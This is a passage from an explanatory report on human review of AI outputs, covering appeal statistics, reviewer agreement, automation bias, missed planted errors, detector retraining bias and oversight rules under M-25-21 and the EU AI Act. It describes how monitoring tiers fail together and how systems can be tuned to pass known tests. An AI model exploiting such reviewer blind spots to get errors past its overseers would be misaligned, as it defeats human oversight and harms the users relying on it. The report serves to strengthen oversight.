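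| Default decision for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Including default decisions would raise the share decided in users' favour to 88%, but a default decision shows only that the platform failed to supply the content, not that it was wrong.

Like Anthropic's 10.6%, the 59% figure is not an error rate. It also depends on the mix of disputes. The centre disagreed with platforms' decisions on 63% of posts left up, 52% of posts removed and 35% of account suspensions. Almost half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Campaign groups, which choose strong examples, submitted many of these. In one batch of racist comments about footballers, the centre disagreed with Instagram in all 20 cases it had reviewed.

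The results are still useful because an independent reviewer found 1,714 mistakes that the platforms' own processes had not corrected. They also suggest that the platforms moderate Slovak badly, since a Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed disputes, mostly over hate speech in that language. A platform could check this by reviewing a random sample of posts in Slovak.

The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions but could review fewer than 150, because platforms rarely sent the content behind the suspension. Some platforms said they could not find it, and others sent only the user's profile text. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. The 35% figure therefore comes from a small group of cases that the platforms in effect selected, and they may have been more willing to send content that supported their decisions.

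Winning an appeal does not guarantee a remedy either. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. It is pressing platforms to report what they do after each decision. Without those reports, users who win may never find out whether the decision had any effect.

### Appeals that get no answer

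Every week, the centre hears from frustrated users who have won by default but still cannot get an independent review of their suspension. Some banned users of AI chatbots make a similar complaint on public forums, writing that their appeals went unanswered or received a standard refusal without reasons. Such posts cannot show how common the problem is, since people whose appeals went smoothly have little reason to post.

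Anthropic says in a notice on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and an increase in email. The notice gives no expected waiting time.

Delays are unsurprising given the number of appeals. Anthropic received about 2,200 a day in the first half of 2026, up from about 280 in the previous half-year. If each appeal took five minutes to read, the reading alone would require about 30 people working six hours a day, seven days a week, compared with four in the previous half-year. Anthropic does not publish how many people review appeals or how much of the work software does.

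It also does not publish how many appeals it has decided. Of the 398,000 appeals, 42,000 ended in a reversal, but the other 356,000 could include refusals and cases nobody had looked at yet. If a quarter of all appeals were still waiting, the overturn rate among those decided would be 14%, not 10.6%. Publishing the number of appeals decided and the typical waiting time would resolve this uncertainty.

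A deadline would help users more directly. Companies could promise a decision within, say, two weeks, and prioritize people who depend on their account for work. If they miss the deadline, they could restore limited access, unless the suspension involves a serious danger to others. Some rule-breakers would get back in for a while, but the burden of a slow review would fall on the company, which decides how many reviewers to employ.

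## How reliable human reviewers are

Error rates from random samples, the precision of a detector and the overturn rate of appeals all depend on reviewers' verdicts. If reviewers disagree about what counts as a bad answer, these figures vary with who reviews the outputs. If reviewers miss errors, the system looks better than it is. An organisation can measure disagreement by having several people judge the same outputs, and can measure how often reviewers miss errors by giving them outputs that contain known ones.

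### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of outputs on which two reviewers independently reach the same verdict. When errors are rare, that share can be high even if the reviewers seldom agree on which outputs are bad. If two people read the same 1,000 answers and each marks a different 20 as seriously wrong, they still agree on 96% of the answers.

| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: sound | Total |
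| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer: wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| First reviewer: sound | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 970 of the 1,000 answers, or 97%. But they agree on only 5 of the 35 answers that at least one of them marked as wrong.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer had marked the same number of answers wrong but picked them at random. Two such reviewers would both choose "wrong" 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time and both choose "sound" 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time, so pₑ is 96.08%. Kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each reviewer had marked half the answers wrong and they had still agreed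 on 97%, kappa would be 0.94.

Kappa is unstable when errors are rare because it then depends on only a few items. If the two reviewers had agreed on 10 wrong answers instead of 5, kappa would have doubled to 0.49. The whole table is therefore worth publishing along with kappa.

Other statistics work for larger panels and graded scales. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than differences between reviewers. None of these statistics measures accuracy, since two reviewers with the same misconception can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

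### Two panels of mental health experts

Experts judging chatbots' replies on mental health agreed poorly in one study and fairly well in another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. After spending 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. Even so, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.30 for every quality. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

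The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response acknowledged the limits of an AI. One gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

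Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which evaluated VERA-MH, a safety test for how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Three of the study's six clinicians rated each conversation.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 360 single responses, covering ten kinds of risk | 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, all testing for suicide risk |
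| Ratings | Scores from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | One of four categories in each of five areas, using a 30-item form |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and practice, then a check on agreement after every 30 conversations |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The rubric probably explains much of the gap. Reviewers using the VERA-MH form look for things they can point to in the text, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The form also has a rule for the question that divided the psychiatrists. A chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI is rated "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Under that rule, the strict and the lenient psychiatrist should have given the same rating, whatever they thought of the rule.

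Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies, and that more training or discussion would not have resolved this. The argument is convincing for questions such as how firmly a chatbot should direct a suicidal user. It is less convincing for the AI reminder, because an organisation can set a policy on whether to require it. A clear rubric makes verdicts consistent, but reviewers who follow it will still reach wrong verdicts if the policy is wrong.

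Other differences favoured VERA-MH. Its simulated users ranged from people at no risk of suicide to people in immediate danger, and reviewers agree more easily when the cases differ clearly. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, so they may share habits that outside clinicians do not.

Even with an alpha of 0.77, the three clinicians had some serious disagreements. They were unanimous on 75% of ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common split, at 28% of disagreements, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". A company that used one clinician per conversation would sometimes pass a response that another clinician considered dangerous.

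### Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers also miss errors they would recognise if someone pointed them out. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edited them as needed before "sending" them. Four drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a misspelt medicine name, outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency that the draft treated as a stomach bug.

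In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts that contained four errors in total. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Each error got past at least 13 doctors, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Yet 90% considered the drafts trustworthy.

The simulation had no comparison group of doctors writing replies from scratch, who might also have missed the blood clot. It therefore shows how weak this kind of check can be, but not how much of the weakness comes from the AI. The share of errors that reviewers catch still affects which outputs are worth reviewing. In the earlier cost example, if reviewers caught only a third of errors instead of 80%, the chance of a serious error would have to be at least 1.2%, rather than 0.5%, to justify a review.

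Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group saw the original recommendations, and the other saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

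The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Participants didn't have to use the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Automation bias may explain only part of that difference. The first group had correct advice on every case, which probably raised its scores, so the second group may have lost useful help as well as being misled. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

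The bias varies in strength. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read lung samples with help from an image-analysis AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. One possible reason is that pathologists examine the sample itself, whereas a doctor who skims a plausible draft may never go back to the patient's message.

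### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people can distinguish them from their surroundings about as well as when they are common, but need more evidence before reporting one. The effect was not significantly smaller in professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than in novices. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, so the true average may be lower than the published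 average.

Lapses of attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared people searching for common and rare targets and concluded that they missed the rare ones mainly because their minds wandered.

These experiments used images, and reading text may be different. If the effect does carry over to text, it would affect random sampling the most. In the running example, one in seven flagged answers is seriously wrong, compared with one in 500 answers picked at random.

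### Ceremonial and substantive review

A review is substantive when the reviewer has a realistic chance of finding an error and the power to act on it, and ceremonial when approval is a formality. A reviewer who approves 300 decisions in six hours has 72 seconds for each, which may not be enough to open the file. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that calls for human oversight often don't specify who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the system.

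The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more specific. ICO's *Human review* warns that automation bias can make a review meaningless, in which case people may lose their legal protection against fully automated decisions. The regulator expects organisations to:

- choose reviewers with suitable qualifications, train them, and give them the authority and independence to challenge decisions
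- keep caseloads manageable
- log every time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons
- have a way to review decisions again, for example if one reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

An override log is useful but can be hard to interpret. If reviewers never overrule the AI in 1,000 decisions, the AI may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking. If a separate audit puts the AI's error rate at 2%, the reviewers have probably let about 20 errors through. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation feeds in deliberately misleading information to see whether reviewers object.

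Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and override or stop them. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the article calls "automation bias". Article 14 is among the high-risk rules postponed to December 2027.

Article 14's awareness requirement is modest. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The article's other provisions, particularly the power to override, may help more, but only if reviewers notice that something is wrong.

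### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this sequence with 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

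When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support the AI, but in 2 of 25 if none did. A citation that merely looks relevant can lead a reviewer to drop a correct judgement, even though citations are meant to make AI answers easier to check.

Chanda and colleagues did not include a group that saw the AI's answer first, so their results do not show that judging before seeing it helps. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The clearer advantage of judging first is that it leaves a record, so an organisation can count how often reviewers changed their verdict and check whether the changes were improvements.

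Working through the case independently takes the reviewer time. For drafted replies, a doctor could do a quicker version by reading the patient's message and noting the main action needed, such as "possible clot, emergency department", before opening the draft.

Another remedy is to show reviewers a warning alongside the AI's answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, who again had AI recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating that three other AI models gave each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit depends on the three models detecting the error, and a green light on a wrong answer could make automation bias worse.

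### Blind double review

In blind double review, two or more people judge the same output without seeing one another's verdicts. This reveals disagreements that would go unnoticed if only disputed cases got a second opinion, as in Utah's prescription pilot. How much it reduces missed errors depends on how the organisation combines the verdicts.

Suppose each reviewer catches a third of errors, like the average doctor in the simulation, and reviewers' misses are independent. If three people review each output and the majority decides, they catch only 26% of errors, fewer than one person alone. If a single objection is enough to escalate the output, they catch 70%. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors, a majority catches 90%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the gains would be smaller.

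In an experiment described in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students looked for images of cancerous blood cells, which made up 10% of the set, and missed 51% of them on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate.

Asking reviewers for a probability instead of a yes or no can reduce misses. In a later experiment on a medical labelling app, where 20% of the cells were cancerous, combining nine yes-or-no verdicts missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities and Epping and colleagues corrected these using images with known answers, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%.

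### Planted errors

Planting errors in reviewers' normal work can both measure and improve their performance. If a reviewer catches 18 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 42% to 75%. If the same reviewer finds errors in 0.12% of randomly sampled answers, the true rate is probably nearer 0.2%. This correction assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The organisation also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a user.

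Planted items can reduce misses because they make errors seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real ones without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real one. Planting misspelt medicine names may therefore do little to help doctors notice a missing warning about a blood clot.

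Epping and colleagues gave 290 people on the labelling app feedback on test images planted among the unlabelled ones. People missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms when 50% of the test images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. This trade-off is usually worthwhile for rare and serious errors, because a second reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but won't see an error that the first reviewer passed.

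Other remedies for missed rare targets have a weaker record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of experiments in which neither having two people search together nor forcing people to slow down helped. Only short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, helped. Becker and colleagues note that later research on having two searchers has had mixed results.

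Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes people even more reluctant to report a rare target, probably because they are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find. It is therefore better to give immediate feedback on planted errors than on every routine item.

### Rubrics, adjudication and workload

The contrast between the two mental health panels suggests that a detailed rubric improves agreement, but the panels differed in too many other ways to prove it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) offer some further evidence in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI-written medical notes. They had language models grade how serious it was to leave out particular facts. Two models agreed with a kappa of 0.18 without a written rubric, and two models reached 0.66 with one. The second pair included a different model and graded a larger set of facts, so the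 rubric may not account for the whole increase. When two clinicians separately applied the rubric to 32 findings, they matched the existing grade in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away.

Adjudication means that a senior reviewer or a discussion settles a disagreement. It works well when reviewers disagree about a fact, such as what the current vaccination guidance says. It is less suitable for a dispute over values, where the adjudicator may impose a personal view one case at a time. Averaging the scores doesn't resolve such a dispute either. If one psychiatrist gives a response 4 and another gives it 2, the average of 3 represents neither standard. The organisation should instead decide on a policy, add it to the rubric and have reviewers regrade the affected cases.

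*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental strain. This indirectly supports the ICO's demand for manageable caseloads but does not show how many items a reviewer can manage. An organisation can find out by spreading planted errors through the day. If reviewers catch 70% in the first two hours and 50% in the sixth hour, the shift is too long.

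### Who does the reviewing

Reviewers range from salaried specialists to people competing for small prizes on an app. The VERA-MH clinicians rated conversations as part of their regular jobs. On the labelling app that Epping and colleagues studied, people had to label at least 200 images to qualify for a prize, and prizes ranged from $30 for first place to $1 for eighth to twelfth place. Rankings depended on accuracy on the test images, which gave people a reason to be careful, whereas contractors paid per item have a reason to hurry.

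Contract reviewers may also know less about the product and find it harder to challenge the client's rules. The ICO expects organisations that outsource reviews to check that the contractor carries them out at the right stage and as directed. A company can also test contractors with the same planted errors it uses for its own staff, and give them a direct way to report rules that do not work.

Some reviewers spend their days reading about suicide, abuse and violence. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Distress probably lowers the quality of review too, because people may skim material they find painful, and experienced reviewers may leave. The VERA-MH clinicians had access to mental health support while they rated simulated conversations about suicide. People who read real ones all day need at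 least as much support, along with regular breaks and time on other work.

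## How the tiers work together

Even careful reviewers can judge only the outputs that reach them, and the selection differs by tier. The table shows how likely reviewers at each tier are to find each of six kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Before launch | Random sampling | Flagged items | Appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | Good: a few hundred test cases will include several | Good: the sample also gives the rate | Varies: the detector has to recognise it | Fair: some users will complain |
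| Rare | Poor, unless someone thinks to test for it | Poor: most samples will include few or none | Best: software scores every output | Fair, if the user notices |
| New | Poor: nobody has written a test for it | Good, once it is frequent enough | Poor: the detector has had no examples to learn from | Good, if the user notices |
| Gradual worsening | Poor: it starts after the tests | Best: reviewers repeat the same measurement | Poor: flags also vary with the threshold | Poor: appeals also vary with how easy it is to appeal |
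| Wrongful restriction | Fair: testers can send harmless requests that look risky | Good, if the sample includes blocked outputs | Poor: the detector is often the cause | Best: the person knows what they did |
| Harm the user does not notice | Good, if experts know what to test | Good, if reviewers can recognise it | Fair, if the detector has learned to recognise it | None: nobody appeals |

Errors that are rare and invisible to users are the hardest to find, because only the automatic detector is likely to catch them. GOV.UK Chat's wrong answer about capital gains tax was invisible to users, and it took outside tax specialists to find it.

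An organisation can easily leave wrongful restrictions out of a random sample by accident. If it samples from "all answers delivered in March", the sample cannot include answers that the software wrongly blocked. Blocked answers and suspended accounts need their own samples.

### Using one tier's findings in another

When reviewers find a wrong answer in a random sample, the team can add the question to the tests that each new version must pass before launch. It should add variants as well, since developers may fix an answer about giving away a house without fixing the same mistake about giving away shares. It should also withhold some of the sampled errors from the developers. Otherwise they may adjust the system until it passes every question they know about, and the pass rate will no longer show how the system handles other questions.

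Reversed appeals can show that a detector's threshold is too low. If most reversals come from one rule, the organisation can raise the threshold for that rule alone. But people rarely appeal when software wrongly lets something through, so appeals are evidence only of wrongful blocks. Suppose the assistant in the running example blocked every flagged answer and let users appeal. Moving from the original threshold to the high one would remove 718 false alarms a day and let through another 40 serious errors. The number of appeals would fall, but appeals wouldn't reveal the additional errors. If the company set thresholds using appeals alone, it would tend to keep raising them, so it also needs to review a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many serious errors get through.

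A rise in the error rate at any tier should lead to fuller review, as it does in Recidiviz's staged launches. A large service cannot go back to checking everything, because reading 100,000 answers a day at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. But if the extra errors come from one topic with 1,000 answers a day, reviewers can read all 1,000 in 50 hours. If the errors affect every topic and began with an update, restoring the previous version will be quicker than any review.

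### Retraining a detector on its own flags

Reviewers label every flagged item as they work, so their verdicts are convenient training data for the next version of the detector. But the data is a biased sample because the old detector chose the items.

Suppose the 200 serious errors each day consist of 150 invented facts and 50 missing warnings. The detector flags 148 of the invented facts but only 12 of the missing warnings. If the flagged errors are used to train a new detector, missing warnings will make up only 7.5% of the errors in its training data, though they are a quarter of all errors, and it will learn mostly about invented facts. If the new detector then flags only 8 missing warnings a day, the next set of training data will contain even fewer. Reviewers may not notice, because a larger share of the outputs flagged for them could contain real errors than before.

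The bias is worse if the team labels every unflagged answer as sound to get enough sound examples. The new detector's training data would then include 38 answers a day that are missing a warning but labelled as sound.

Testing the new version on flagged items leaves out the errors the old detector missed. The old detector flagged every error in that set, so its recall there is 100% by definition. A new version that caught far more missing warnings would score no higher on recall and could score lower.

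The remedy is to train and test the detector on some answers it did not select. A random sample is the fairest source but contains few errors. If reviewers read 440 random answers a day, they will find only about five of the detector's misses in a month. The team can supplement these by reading more answers from just below the threshold and writing examples of errors it knows the detector misses. For testing, it should weight the sampled answers to account for their chance of selection, as in stratified sampling, and report results on the written examples separately.

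### Dividing the reviewers' time

Suppose the reviewers in the running example have 80 hours a day between them, enough to read 1,600 answers at three minutes each. The 1,158 flags take 58 hours. In the other 22 hours, they can read about 440 answers picked at random.

If the only goal is to catch errors, random reading is a poor use of those 22 hours. About once every six days, the 440 answers will include an error that the detector missed. If the team instead lowered the threshold slightly and read 440 answers from just below the old threshold, it would catch two or three more errors every day.

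If the detector missed 40 errors a day, a team that reviewed only flagged outputs would catch a few errors but couldn't tell whether the detector was missing 4, 40 or 400. Reviewing random samples for a month would give only a rough estimate, but it would rule out 400.

Random reading is most valuable when something changes. Suppose an update causes 200 new errors a day, of a kind that the detector does not recognise. The assistant's error rate doubles and the queue of flags stays the same, but the random sample now contains about seven unflagged errors a week instead of one. If the team investigates whenever it finds five or more unflagged errors in a week, it will detect the fault in the first week 86% of the time, with a false alarm in about 1% of normal weeks. If it counted all the errors in the sample, including flagged ones, a limit with the same false alarm rate would detect the fault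 in the first week only 46% of the time, because the errors that the detector already catches add random variation.

Random answers can also wait until the queue of flags is short, which makes the sample easy to cut. If flags grow by 30% a year, they will fill all 80 hours in about 15 months, and a busy manager will probably cut the sample first. A fixed daily minimum of random answers would prevent this. Appeals and tests of new versions need their own hours.

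### Spot checks and holds in an insurance test

Another way to divide human attention is to choose a level of review for each decision. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) tested this on appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. The software rules on the appeal, generates arguments against its ruling and assigns the case to one of four levels. At the lowest level, the ruling takes effect without review. At the next, it takes effect and people check a 10% sample of such rulings. At the top two, the software holds the ruling until a person approves it.

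The test had only 11 cases. According to the case-by-case results, four rulings went to the spot check, and the software held the other seven for review. Nine of the 11 rulings were right, and the software held both wrong ones. Seck's text instead reports ten right and five spot-checked. By the case-by-case count, two simpler AI agents got five and four cases right, and neither could hold a ruling for review.

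This is very weak evidence that the software holds the right rulings. If it had picked seven cases at random, it would have held both wrong rulings 38% of the time. The four spot-checked rulings were all correct, but with so few cases the true error rate at that level could be as high as 53%. A 10% spot check would let about nine in ten of those errors take effect unseen. Seck also chose the cases to expose weaknesses the design was meant to fix. Seck reports no reviews by people, so the test cannot show whether a reviewer would have corrected the two wrong rulings.

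One of the wrong rulings shows a risk of having software check itself. The patient's request covered two levels of the spine, and only one met the criteria. The software first ruled, correctly, that the insurer should approve part of the request. It then generated arguments against that ruling and wrongly changed it to full approval. It found problems with the new ruling too and held the case, so the outcome depended on a human reviewer.

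### Estimating the total from two sources

Detector flags and user reports give an organisation two lists of errors, and it is tempting to estimate the total from how much they overlap. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish have marks, then about a fifth of all the fish do, so the lake contains about 500. In general:

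estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both lists

The assistant in the running example makes 6,000 serious errors a month, and its detector flags 4,800 of them. Suppose users report 300 errors, and the detector also flagged 150 of those. The formula gives 4,800 × 300 ÷ 150 = 9,600, which is 60% too high.

The formula assumes the detector is as likely to flag the errors users report as any others. Here it flags 80% of all errors but only half of the reported ones, because users report about 3% of the errors it flags and 12.5% of those it misses. This difference in reporting could easily arise if reviewers correct many of the flagged errors before users have a reason to complain.

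The opposite bias is more dangerous. If users and the detector both catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones, the detector might have flagged 285 of the 300 reported errors. The estimated total would then be about 5,050, and the detector would appear to miss only 250 errors a month instead of the actual 1,200.

Using a random sample as the second list avoids both biases, because random selection favours neither kind of error. In a month, the reviewers' 13,200 random answers include about 26 serious errors, of which the detector flagged about 21. The estimated total is therefore 4,800 × 26 ÷ 21, or about 5,900 serious errors. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 5,200 to 7,700, but it contains the true number. User reports are still useful for finding individual errors, and the two original lists together give a minimum of 4,950.

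### Why several checks can fail together

If three checks each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if a tenth of all errors are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, about 10% get through, even if each check still misses only 20% overall. With 200 serious errors a day, that is about 20 missed errors instead of one or two.

A shared rubric can give all three tiers the same blind spot. If the rubric covers only whether each statement matches official guidance, pre-launch graders will pass an answer that leaves out an important condition. Reviewers who use the same rubric for random samples and complaints will pass it too, so the system will appear to work well at all three tiers.

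Using one contractor to review both flagged items and appeals is also risky. Its reviewers may all receive the same training, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. The contractor has a commercial reason not to find too many faults in its own work. An organisation can reduce these risks by giving appeals, or a small part of the random sample, to reviewers who don't work for that contractor.

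Checks that rely on the same AI model may fail together because the judge finds the assistant's mistakes as plausible as the assistant did. Seck cites a study in which Gu and colleagues examined six multi-agent AI systems across 3,600 medical cases. Agents with the same weaknesses sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer. In 24–38% of cases, depending on the dataset, the group suppressed a correct minority opinion. A judge from another developer should help, but it may have learned some of the same misconceptions from similar training data.

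A team can measure these shared failures by planting errors at the start of the process and running them through every check. If 30 out of 300 get past all the checks, the estimated leak rate is 10%, even if multiplying the separate miss rates gives 0.8%. People who did not write the rubric should write the planted errors, because those who wrote it are unlikely to think of errors it doesn't cover.

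### M-25-21 and federal agencies

Some governments now require several kinds of review for the same system. The US memorandum on high-impact federal AI, M-25-21, was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. This guidance tells agencies to follow M-25-21 wherever the two conflict.

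OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers three of the four tiers, but it requires periodic review only "where feasible" and appeals only "when appropriate". Agencies must also let users and the public send feedback. The memorandum does not specifically require detectors. The periodic review need not use a random sample, and the memorandum sets no sample size or maximum error rate for it. An agency could reread a few convenient cases and call that a periodic review, although the memorandum requires monitoring designed to detect unforeseen problems and changes after deployment.

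Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the news site contacted 28 of them:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on all the required practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.
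- NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that monitoring plans were unfinished and the independent review was incomplete.
- The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some uses as not high-impact, which removed the requirements.
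- Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services were among the departments that had published no update.

These inventories are the agencies' own accounts. They show whether an agency says it has a process, but not how many outputs people read or how many errors they found.

Relabelling may become more common. OPM says an AI's output is generally not "a principal basis" for a decision, and so not high-impact, if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches their own conclusion. An agency can therefore use AI to summarise and assess job applicants without following M-25-21's minimum practices, as long as an official reviews each case in this way. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that such a tool can still strongly affect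 who gets the job.

The objection is strong because OPM's approach lets an official's review replace several other checks. Automation bias may lead the official to miss the AI's errors, and an agency would discover this through testing and monitoring. OPM partly addresses the problem by telling agencies to treat a use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output, and to establish the accuracy of AI screening by sampling, especially from applicants the AI would rule out. Applicants must also keep any existing right to ask for reconsideration. The guidance would be more convincing if it required agencies to test officials with planted errors, since a written rationale does not prove that a review was independent.

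OMB also lets agencies waive the practices for a particular system if compliance would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary where law and policy allow. By April 2026 hardly any agencies had used one. A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, criticised the lack of independent review, public notice or an expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact systems, but that depends on the same officer applying them faithfully.

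Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where feasible. The exemption makes it easier to try a tool before building a full review process. But it also loosens the rules when an agency knows least about the tool's errors, so people should still check every output in a pilot that affects real decisions.

### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

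Article 72 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. They must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. Where relevant, developers must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

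A developer that waited for complaints would probably not meet this duty, which is to collect data actively. But the article does not require developers to sample outputs at random or to have people read any of them. It also excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, so the developer of a police tool may never learn about some of the tool's most serious errors.

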